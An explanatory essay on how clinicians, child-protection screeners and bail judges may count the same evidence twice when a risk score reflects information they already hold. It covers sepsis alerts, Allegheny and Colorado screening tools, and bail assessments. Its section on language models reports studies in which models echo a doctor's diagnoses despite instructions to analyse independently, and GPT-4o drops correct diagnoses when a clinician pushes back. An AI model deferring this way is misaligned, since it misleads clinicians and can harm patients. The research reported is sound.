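In the last row, a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than any other patient, so the flag had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Over the whole stay, the ratio was about 3.7. If the doctor in the example took that figure at face value, her estimate of the probability of sepsis would rise from 30% to 61% because of her own prescription.

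The model's reliance on orders explains only some of the fall in accuracy, because there is also less information of every kind early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, with no orders. When they made the same cut, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By this rough comparison, more than half of the drop would have happened even if Epic's model had never used an order.

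The method may also have slightly understated both models' performance because it represented each stay by its highest score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis typically stayed 86 hours and so had far more chances to record a high score. This could explain why Epic's model did slightly worse than guessing.

### Does the current version have the same problem?

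Epic released a second version in 2022. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first, according to company figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 findings therefore remain relevant.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems. Before patients met the formal criteria, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. The AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 at each site, compared with 0.15 for the first version in Kamran and colleagues' study. When the new version correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1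 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the site. At the study's thresholds, however, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

The AUCs are not comparable between the two studies, because Wong and colleagues included many short emergency visits by people who were probably easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. The first version also did better on their data than in the earlier study. But the small drop within the same set of patients is good evidence that the new version doesn't depend mainly on those three kinds of order.

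The model may still pick up clinicians' suspicion in other ways. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication, procedures and nurses' assessments among the model's inputs, and a nurse may record a worrying change before a doctor orders anything. A doctor can also suspect sepsis for some time before placing an order. Wong and colleagues' study did not record what clinicians thought before the alert, so its results do not show how much the alert added to what they already suspected.

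The study's definition of sepsis creates another problem. A patient counted as having a suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody suspected could not count as a case. A model trained on such data learns partly to predict what clinicians will suspect, which is not quite the same as predicting disease. Once alerts are live, an alert can also help make its own prediction correct, because a doctor who responds by ordering a culture and giving antibiotics fulfils part of the definition.

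At Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston, the second version ran without showing clinicians its scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 over 31,951 hospital stays there, so self-fulfilling alerts can't be the main reason for the model's good results. That figure is based on each patient's highest score, taken from the last eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. When the researchers instead compared each hour's score with what happened in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and only about 4% of alerts were right.

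When an alert did come in time, it typically preceded the formal onset of sepsis by two hours. By then, the doctor may already suspect sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and recommended starting antibiotics, on average, 7.0 hours before the formal onset. Clinicians answering a survey about sepsis are probably quicker to think of it than doctors on a busy ward, so the gap between suspicion and formal onset may be smaller in practice.

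Some developers of other tools now check for this kind of overlap themselves. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* identifies the tests clinicians order on suspicion as a source of bias and reports control analyses that measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to the model's predictions.

### Language models that have read the diagnosis

A sepsis model can only infer a doctor's suspicion from her orders, but she may state it directly to a language model when she pastes in her notes or asks whether it agrees with her working diagnosis.

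In a randomised trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the model analysed each case first. In the other, the doctors wrote down three possible diagnoses and their proposed next steps, then gave the model these answers with the case. The model was told to complete an independent analysis before considering the doctor's view.

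The model often repeated the doctor's diagnoses in a list that was meant to be independent. When it had seen the doctor's three diagnoses, its list included all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers decided on this check only after noticing the pattern, and it covered 58 encounters drawn from two of the six cases.

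A larger study by several of the same researchers supports the finding. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published hospital cases, running each case 20 times. The models named at least three of an expert clinician's possible diagnoses in 65.8% of runs without seeing the expert's reasoning, which is ordinary agreement between two readings of the same case. After seeing the reasoning, they did so in 93.5% of runs, although their instructions again called for their own analysis. With doctors' real answers from the trial, GPT-4o's rate rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

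Whether the shift helped depended on whether the clinician had listed the correct diagnosis. Expert reasoning made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include that diagnosis, but the expert's list already contained it, so a model could improve just by copying. When the clinician's list left it out, the models became 5.4 points less likely to include it, on average. The loss was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and roughly zero for Gemini 3 Pro with more time to reason. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and they differ so much that a hospital would have to test whichever one it uses.

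The study also measured what happened when a clinician challenged the model's diagnosis. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the clinician's correct one every time, but it also switched from a correct diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. If either the clinician or the model was right at the outset, GPT-4o's switch has a likelihood ratio of 1.00/0.97, or about 1.03, in the clinician's favour, so it is almost worthless as confirmation. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering switched in about 27% of cases when the clinician was right and 6% or 7% when the model was right, a ratio of about 4. They were much harder to correct, but their agreement was stronger evidence that the clinician was right.

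Models shifted less towards a clinician's poor opinion when the clinician expressed doubt. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident recovered most or all of the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way, and they still benefited from expert reasoning.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the repetition did not obviously harm the doctors' overall performance. They scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the model gave its opinion second and 85% when it went first, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the model went first. Repetition may have contributed to that gap, but those doctors had also seen the model's answer before committing to their own and may have copied it.

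In both groups, at least 96% of doctors said the model's recommendations made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses. For doctors who had gone first, part of the agreement behind that confidence was probably the model repeating their own list. The trial did not measure whether the doctors' confidence was justified.

### Can a returned suspicion still be useful?

Overlap depends on who receives the alert. Suppose the doctor in the sepsis example goes home at 3 pm and a colleague takes over. If the colleague has not heard about the antibiotic, the alert gives her new evidence, because it reflects that someone who examined the patient was worried enough to prescribe it. The same alert could have an overlap coefficient near 1 for the first doctor and near 0 for the second. But if the first doctor mentions her suspicion at the handover, the colleague receives it twice, once from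 the doctor and once from the software.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest uses that do not require the model to provide information the clinician lacks. Managers could use such scores to plan staffing. Because a model of clinicians' actions reflects what the doctor thinks, a hospital could also compare it with a program that analyzes scans. If a doctor's orders after a lung scan imply that she thinks the patient is safe, but the program detects a clot, one of them has made a mistake and someone should look again.

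An alert can also prompt a doctor to act on something she already believes. Amin and colleagues' definition of marginal value excludes this benefit because it assumes that anyone with the right estimate will make the right decision. In practice, a doctor may order a test and then be called away. In about two-thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan, the clinicians' first relevant order was for a lactate test or a blood culture rather than treatment, so a reminder after that order might save time.

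The evidence on whether Epic's first model saved time is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when a hospital used the model. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had reported benefits to patients when they built the same model into their work in other ways. Such benefits could come from new information, reminders or alerts that reached a different member of staff. To tell these apart, a hospital would have to record who already suspected sepsis when the alert arrived.

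## How does a family's record enter a child-protection decision twice?

A call screener who reads a family's file and then its risk score gets much of the same information twice. In Allegheny County, this overlap is part of the design. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the score uses only information the screener can already see but may not have time to study or know how to weigh.

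### From the phone call to the score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the state's definition of abuse. The county can choose which of the other reports to investigate. These mostly concern neglect and make up 85% of the reports in Rittenhouse and colleagues' data. A screener takes down the allegation, looks up everyone involved in the county's database, and assesses the risk to the child and the threat to the child's immediate safety. The screener runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool only after these steps. A supervisor then reviews the whole report and decides whether to investigate.

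For each child in the home, the tool estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal if the county investigates, but the screener sees only the highest score. If that score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, a "high-risk protocol" label replaces the number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default. Investigators never see the score.

| Information | Used in the score | Available to the screener | Shared |
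|---|---|---|---|
| Past reports and other child-protection history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Court, jail and juvenile probation records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mental health and addiction treatment through the county | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ages and number of people involved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Current allegation | Broad category only | In detail | Partly |
| The caller's likely motive | No | Often | No |
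| Whether a listed adult still sees the child | No | Sometimes | No |
| Race | No | Often | No |

This list probably overstates the overlap for many screeners. Before the tool arrived, the county could not confirm that a screener had looked at the records, and screeners and supervisors told Rittenhouse and colleagues that they focus mainly on the child's age and the allegation. Most of the information in the score is new to a screener who works that way.

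### A family with four unfounded reports

Suppose that a court would order a removal in 10% of families like this one if the county investigated, which is odds of 1 to 9. The county has already received four reports of neglect about the family, and each time an investigator found no maltreatment. A fifth report now makes much the same allegation. Suppose also that a history like this is three times as common among families in which a removal follows as among the rest, and that it is the only thing that makes this family's score high. The history and the score then each have a likelihood ratio of 3. (All of these numbers are invented.)

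| What the screener did with the past reports | Her estimate before the score | Correct estimate after it | Her estimate if she treats the score as new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read them and took them at face value | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Read them and had good reason to dismiss them | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Had no time to read them | 10% | 25% | 25% |

The first row shows ordinary double counting. In the second, the screener has learned that the father made all four earlier reports during a custody dispute and that they reveal nothing about the child. If she then accepts the score without adjusting it, the reports she rejected still influence her decision through the score, so they count once when they should not count at all.

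The supervisor is in a worse position, because the report contains the file, the screener's recommendation and the score. A supervisor who treated these as three independent pieces of evidence would put the chance of removal at 75%.

The county has some of the data needed to measure this overlap. In a 2018 study by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises, screeners rated risk and safety from 1 to 3. Their decisions followed these ratings more closely than they followed the score. An analyst could test how much the score adds to ratings that screeners made before seeing it, although selective labels would be a problem here too.

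### How a report raises the next score

The record can also grow without any change in the home:

1. A caller reports a dirty house, and the county investigates.
2. The investigator finds no maltreatment and closes the case, but the report stays in the county's database.
3. Another caller reports the same house. The earlier report raises the score, so the county is more likely to investigate again.
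4. After several more calls the score reaches 18, and investigation becomes the default.

One worker described a family that the county had just investigated and found to be coping. An anonymous caller then repeated the allegation, and the family scored as high-risk again. Past reports raise the score, so persistent callers may be enough to keep a family scoring as high-risk.

The first version of the tool, which also predicted repeat reports, was more exposed to this problem. A parent who kept making reports out of spite would have raised the score and then, by reporting again, made its prediction come true. The county stopped predicting repeat reports because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. A caller can't bring about a court-ordered removal so easily. But the investigators and judges involved in removals presumably read the same history, and if a long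 file makes them more willing to remove a child, past reports will predict removals partly for that reason.

A long file can also mean repeated neglect, so ignoring it would be a mistake too. Neither the county's figures nor the interviews with its workers show how much of a typical score comes from the loop.

### When the score lost part of the record

A software fault gave researchers an unusual chance to see what screeners do when a family's score doesn't match its file. During the tool's first year and a half, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so some families' scores left out parts of their histories. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with recalculated ones for 11,802 reports. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

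Screeners' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of cases to investigation if the score was too low, and around 30% if it was correct or too high. Among the families investigators visited in this range, they later opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

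The history missing from the scores was still in the file, so a screener who added the score to her own reading would have counted that history once for underscored families and twice for families with correct scores. That would have led her to investigate underscored families less often than others at the same true risk. But among families whose correct score called for the high-risk label, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score appeared on the screen.

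This is limited evidence against double counting. Families with badly wrong scores may have had more alarming allegations. Some inputs, such as who the alleged perpetrator was, also changed as cases developed, so a recalculated score could include facts that emerged after the decision. Screeners were also worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Except in the top range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families correctly given the same score, which suggests that the score itself had some influence on their decisions.

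The investigation rate for families who qualified for the high-risk label rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards, which is harder to explain. If the displayed score did not affect decisions about these families, something else must have raised the rate, perhaps closer reading of the files.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners caught the errors largely because they still had the records and had learned to interpret them before the tool existed. The overlap between the screeners' evidence and the tool's was useful here, since a person who has none of a tool's evidence can't check its inputs. Screeners' skill at interpreting the records may fade, however. Other researchers interviewed nine call screeners in 2021, and four had never done the job without the tool.

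### What do workers think is in the score?

Those interviews are the basis of two 2022 papers, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues) and *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues). The researchers interviewed the nine screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them work. Because both papers draw on the same 13 people, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

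Nine of the 13 said that the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services or the courts, and too low if they had little. In one case, a judge had asked the county to look into the family of a child who was already in custody. The family had used behavioural health services more than 50 times. The screener predicted a high score, and the tool gave a 20, but the screener still wanted to turn the case away because they thought an investigation would serve no purpose. Other screeners disregarded high scores that they attributed to "retaliation reports" between separated parents.

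This looks like compensation for overlap, since the workers treated a high score as a restatement of history they had already considered. Kawakami and colleagues describe screeners who bet on the score before running the tool and often guessed well. A score that a screener can predict from the file gives her no new facts about the family, though it may still help her judge how much weight the known facts deserve. But the scores also often surprised the workers, so the overlap was far from complete.

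The workers were correcting for inputs they had to guess at, because the county told them little about the model, partly to stop them from manipulating it. They knew that repeated reports raised the score, but they wrongly thought that larger families always scored higher. The score rose with the number of alleged victims, parents and perpetrators, but fell with the number of children. Some workers believed that welfare payments counted against a family. The county had removed welfare records from the model in November 2018, so a worker who discounts a score for that reason is correcting for an overlap that no longer exists.

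Some workers also followed high scores against their own judgment because they believed the county's analysts were watching how often they overrode the tool. In the data, these decisions look like too much trust in the score, even though the workers never changed their minds about the families. One participant avoided entering too many kinds of allegation for fear of raising the score unfairly. When screeners do this, their judgment becomes an input to the tool, as a doctor's test order does in a hospital model.

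Transcripts of caseworkers' discussions show similar reasoning. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm overemphasized historical data and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decisions to match it. Disregarding the score would keep them from double counting, but it would also keep them from learning anything new from it. Neither the transcripts nor the interviews show whether the workers corrected by the right amount.

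### Racial gaps before and after the tool

If Black families face more unjustified reports, as several of the Allegheny workers believed, a score built on past reports could pass that bias on. Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child who scores 15 or more. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with corrected data from the county. Under the rule, 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

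Workers who discounted long records would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that they did. The rule would also have investigated many more children overall, and the county never meant the tool to decide alone. The tool was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original analysis but 2 points less accurate in the corrected one, so Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate.

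Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 in which the county could choose whether to investigate. Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, have a stake in the result because they built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data analytics consultancy.

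Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Among the highest-scoring families, it reduced the gap by 6.0 points, or 65%. (The county's summary gives 83%, a figure from a 2023 draft.) The gap in removals within three months fell by about half, though that estimate is less certain. The overall gap in investigations fell sharply when the county introduced the tool and then widened again, but the improvement among the highest-scoring families lasted. Other changes around 2016 could have contributed, though in a randomised trial in Colorado, reported in *Better Together?* (2025), access to a score also narrowed racial gaps.

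These results show neither double counting nor compensation for it, because much of the improvement seems to come from the high-risk default, and a screener who follows a default isn't weighing the score against her own reading of the file. The default may also contribute to the loop. Among the highest-scoring families, investigations that did not lead to foster care within six months became more common, and each one added to the family's record. By another measure, targeting improved, because investigations that confirmed no allegation became less common.

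### The dispute over the tool

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that the tool has made decisions more complex and left call screeners to correct its biases. According to the county's summary of discussion groups, the 35 participants, who were parents, lawyers, social workers and non-profit administrators, were mostly negative about such tools. They feared more surveillance of families and more racism, and some said the money would do more good if it went directly to families. The county considers these concerns largely unjustified and says that the tool has improved decisions and reduced racial gaps.

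Oregon stopped using a similar algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, in both cases partly over worries about race. Allegheny has kept its tool, and as of mid-2026 the latest version was still the third, from July 2019. In 2024 the county said it would train new screeners in how the tool works and give them feedback on their overrides. That feedback could help them learn when the score adds to what they already know from the file. The county was also considering showing several scores for different outcomes instead of one. If all of them came from the same records, they would overlap with each other as well as with the file.

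## What happened when child-protection workers were given scores at random?

Studies of the Allegheny tool mostly compare decisions before and after it was introduced, so they can't fully separate its effect from other changes around 2016. Researchers in three other American counties avoided this problem by randomly choosing when workers could see a score. In the best documented of these trials, children seem to have come to less harm when the score was available, even though workers could have looked up almost all the information behind it themselves.

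### The Colorado trial

In *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe this trial, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers meet there on weekday mornings to discuss new reports of abuse and neglect, and choose about 30% of the children for investigation.

The tool, like Allegheny's, estimates the chance that the agency will remove a child from home within two years. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 means 14%, and a score of 20 means 48%. The tool's AUC is 0.76. It can use several hundred facts, but most of its predictive power comes from the family's past dealings with child protection. Workers could already look up nearly all of this information. The tool does not use the allegation in the current report.

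A team can therefore read both the history and the allegation, while the score is based only on the history. If the team has read the history and weighed it well, the overlap coefficient is close to 1. In Amin and colleagues' model, such a score could hardly improve the team's decisions.

The trial randomly chose the households for which the team would see a score, and a family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. A team member read the allegation aloud and opened the tool, which showed no score for control families, and then the team discussed what to do. Workers knew what went into the score and were free to ignore it. They wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

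### Fewer injuries, but no more investigations

Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children in the state's hospital records, which the teams could not see. They built a harm index from six kinds of visit that can point to maltreatment, including visits for injuries and for exposure to drugs. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if access to the score had no effect.

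| Outcome | Without the score | Change with access to it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.050 | 0.046 |
| Hospital admissions for injury, per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the harm index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

Teams investigated about the same share of children whether or not they could see a score.

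The evidence for less harm is decent but not strong. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance but not how to combine them, and other methods of combining them give p-values between 0.045 and 0.100. All six kinds of visit became less common, but no single decrease is significant at the 5% level. Software errors in the random assignment forced the researchers to leave out 238 children and let teams see scores for 80 children who belonged in the control group.

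The estimate also changed between drafts, from a 29% fall in injuries in the February 2025 version of *Better Together?* to 21% in a later one. At some point the researchers left out 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow teams that did not use the tool. The tool can't have helped these children, so leaving them out should normally make its effect look larger. If leaving them out is what lowered the estimate, part of the original 29% was chance.

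### Which children did the teams choose?

With or without the tool, teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, so the improvement didn't come from investigating more of the high-scoring children. This may be partly because state law obliges the county to investigate some allegations whatever the family's history. Investigators had also visited 30% of the highest-scoring children in the year before the report, so another visit might have achieved little.

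Access to the scores seems to have changed which children the teams picked to investigate from among those with similar scores. Among the children not picked, later harm was 0.060 standard deviations lower when the team had access to the score, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. Because access was assigned at random, the two groups of families were equally dangerous on average, so teams with the score were apparently better at recognising children they could safely leave alone. Investigators, who did not normally see the scores, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to a score, compared with 6% otherwise.

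The pattern is clearest at the top of the scale. Without the tool, the children with a score of 20 whom teams decided not to investigate later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the tool, the figure was 0.1. Teams did not investigate a larger share of high-scoring children, so they must have chosen different ones, and they must have used something other than the score to choose between children who all scored 20.

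Grimon and Mills think that better choices could account for the whole improvement, but this would require investigations to be very effective. Teams left about 70% of the children uninvestigated, so a fall of 0.060 in that group lowers the average for all children by 0.042. The actual average fell by 0.050. The investigated children therefore did no worse than those in the control group, although they must have been in more danger at the start. Investigations would have had to prevent all of that extra harm. The margins of error are wide enough that the true effect of investigations could be smaller.

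The score itself seems to have influenced decisions about Black children with below-median scores. Teams without the tool investigated roughly 70% of these children, compared with 27% of other children with below-median scores. Teams with the tool investigated about 30% of each group. Only 170 of the children in the trial were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

### Did the score free attention for other facts?

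According to Grimon and Mills, the score saved teams some of the work of piecing together a long history, so they could concentrate on what was new in the report and how it fitted with the past. If they are right, a summary of known facts can help by letting teams pay more attention to facts it leaves out.

The researchers looked for signs of this in the notes that teams typed during their discussions. A program sorted the notes into 131 topics, and a model used those topics to predict whether a team had access to a score, doing slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.55). The researchers also counted two groups of words. Words about family structure, such as "sibling" and "custody", appeared in the notes for 59.2% of children when teams had no access to the score and about 4.1 percentage points more when they did (p = 0.059). Words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", appeared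 for 65.1% without access and 4.3 points more with it (p = 0.039).

Access to the score was assigned at random, so these differences are reasonable evidence that access changed what teams wrote. They are much weaker evidence that teams turned to facts outside the score, because the list of time words includes "previous", "past" and an abbreviation for "history". Talking more about old reports would raise the count just as much as talking more about the new allegation. But the old reports are already in the score, and we would also expect teams to talk about them more if they were double counting.

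The tool's screen lists a separate score for each child in the family, which may explain the extra mentions of siblings. A better test would count details of the new allegation, such as signs of injury. The researchers had planned to look for these, but neither list of words includes them.

Grimon and Mills also found that almost all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases. They identified these cases in three separate ways: the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", the case took at least 15 minutes to discuss, or the child had recently been to hospital. Help with a family's history should be most useful in such cases, so this fits the attention hypothesis. But children in complicated cases also came to more harm without the tool, which left more room for any kind of improvement.

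Discussions did not become significantly shorter, so if the score saved teams time on the history, they must have spent it on something else. The study did not measure how long teams spent on each part of a case.

The random assignment shows, with some uncertainty, that access to the score reduced harm, but it can't show that this happened because the discussions changed. Grimon and Mills accept that seeing any number, high or low, might have helped by reminding teams to think about the family's history. Teams also opened the tool for control families and noted that there was no score, so opening it can't by itself explain the difference. A third group of families, whose teams got only a written reminder to consider the history, would have helped separate the effect of a reminder from that of the score.

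### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided by itself, because state law did not allow it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened to the control group if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores:

1. Where the teams' decision matched this rule, they used the child's real outcome.
2. Where a team had investigated but the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This favours the algorithm.
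3. Where the rule would have investigated but the team had not, they took the child's real outcome and subtracted a hypothetical benefit from an investigation. They repeated the calculation for a range of benefits.

Teams that saw the score still did slightly better than this best case for the algorithm, as long as an investigation lowered a child's harm index by less than 1 standard deviation. That limit is high, since the children whom the county placed in foster care differed from the rest by only about half a standard deviation. But the difference between the teams and the algorithm was well within the margin of error. The rule would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did.

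A second calculation tested whether the county should have made investigation compulsory above some score, much as Allegheny made it the default. Such a rule might have helped teams without the tool, because they were not investigating some high-scoring children who were in great danger. Teams with the tool had already found many such children, so the rule would have added little.

The comparison mainly shows that the teams had valuable information that the rule in the calculation lacked. The rule ignores the allegation, which is often the main reason to investigate. A program that could also read the allegation would compare much better with the teams, so these results don't rule out an algorithm that does better than they do.

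### Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which had a different result. It covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny received a risk score alongside the standard case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at the highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities grew.

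Here the score itself apparently did influence decisions. Supervisors could have been using it correctly, if they had overlooked part of a family's history, or double-counting that history, if they had already taken it into account.

The fall in later reports suggests that the extra help did some good, but reports may also have fallen because children in foster care no longer live with their parents, so there are fewer occasions to report the parents. The fall also doesn't show whether each additional placement was justified.

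### Douglas County

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the third trial in Douglas County, Colorado. Workers with access to a score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. According to *Better Together?*, discussions were also a little shorter, but the trial was too small to detect effects on what later happened to the children. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which randomized which teams saw scores on a given day, not which families had them. A family without a score at its first report could get one at its second, which blurred the comparison over time.

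The transcripts that Wildeman and three colleagues analysed come from this trial and are its most useful evidence on overlap. They cover 207 reports, some of which had a score. Teams spent about three minutes on the family's past records and four and a half on the new report. They then discussed the case and made a first assessment before looking at the score. The tool used 460 facts about past contact with child protection and public benefits, but nothing from the new report.

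When the score agreed with the team, workers took it as support for their decision and moved on, with remarks such as "sounds about right". The researchers never saw them question such a score. Workers often dismissed a score that disagreed with them because of the history it relied on, but the scores that agreed relied on the same kind of history, and the team had read that history a few minutes earlier.

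This is the closest any of the three trials comes to showing double counting. It is not proof, because a score that confirms a worker's decision leaves the decision unchanged. Agreement between the score and the decision may have made workers more confident, but nobody measured this.

Like some of their colleagues in Allegheny, the workers also misjudged which of the information they had was already used in the score. They expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records.

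The researchers found only two reports for which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a worker to go back to the child's cuts, whose cause was unclear. In the other, a score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable about leaving an allegation of sexual abuse to colleagues who already had an open report on the child. The team alerted those colleagues and proposed a single investigation. In both cases the score seems to have prompted workers to look again at the new allegation, as the attention hypothesis predicts, but two cases are too few to generalize from.

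Timing may partly explain why the score had a larger effect in the larger Colorado county. Teams there saw it before their discussion, when it could still influence what they talked about, whereas teams in Douglas County saw it after they had formed a view. None of the trials varied the timing, and the two counties differed in other ways.

A larger study without random assignment found yet another pattern. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a technical fault in a county in the western United States, where teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports but did not affect decisions on higher-risk ones. The effect was modest and faded over time. (Vaithianathan led the development of the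 tool in Grimon and Mills's trial and helped to build Allegheny's.)

### How can a score help if workers already have its inputs?

As in Allegheny, workers can still learn something new from a score if they had no time to read the whole file. Even a team that has read everything may not know how strongly each fact predicts a removal, which the developers of the Colorado tool could estimate from about 500,000 past records.

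If these were the main benefits, however, decisions should have followed the score more closely once teams could see it, and in the Colorado trial they did not. That makes the attention hypothesis more plausible, since it doesn't require high-scoring children to receive more investigations. It also means the model of Amin and colleagues leaves out what may have been the score's main benefit, because in their model advice changes how a person weighs evidence but not which evidence she looks for.

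The Colorado results also give some reason to doubt that double counting was common there. If teams had routinely counted a family's history twice, investigations should have shifted towards children with high scores and away from those with low ones. But some teams may have counted the history twice while others dismissed high scores as information they already had, and these opposite errors could cancel out in the average.

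Neither the Colorado trial nor the Northampton one can measure double counting directly, because both compare decisions made with a score to decisions made without one. The difference shows only the score's net benefit, which could be large even if the score led workers to count some facts twice.

A direct test would also have to vary what workers know before they see the score. Half of the teams, chosen at random, could first read the family's history, and the other half only the new allegation. Each team would record its estimate of the risk before and after seeing the score. The teams that had read the history should change their estimates much less than the others. If both groups changed their estimates equally, the teams that had read the history would be counting it twice.

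## Do judges who override a bail score add information?

Within days of an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant must wait for trial in jail. The hearing usually lasts a few minutes. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require money before release, or order detention. Because the defendant is still legally innocent, the judge mainly considers whether they will return to court and whether they will commit a crime before trial. A bail score estimates how likely each is, mostly from a criminal record that the judge can also read.

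### How one fact reaches the judge several times

Pretrial officers, who prepare cases for these hearings, complete the Public Safety Assessment by looking up the defendant's age and eight facts about past and present charges, convictions and conduct. The tool turns this information into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. In Dane County, another formula combines these results with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release on a signed promise.

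| Information | Used in the assessment | Available to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Past missed court dates | Yes | Yes |
| Past convictions, including violent ones | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the current charge is violent | Yes | Yes |
| Details of the alleged crime, such as a weapon | No | Usually |
| Lawyers' arguments | No | Often |
| The defendant's demeanour | No | Often |

A missed court date raises the score, appears in the record and may come up again in the prosecutor's argument. A violent charge can count even more often. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in pretrial services, mostly in Virginia, where a different tool combines the risk level with the type of charge to produce a recommendation. Officers there can override the recommendation before the judge sees it, and some did so because of the charge, which the judge then reads as well.

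A judge can also count the officer's own opinion twice, once in the score and once in the officer's comments. One officer told Riley that in borderline cases they would "play with" the entries for employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation changed. The resulting score partly reflects that officer's opinion.

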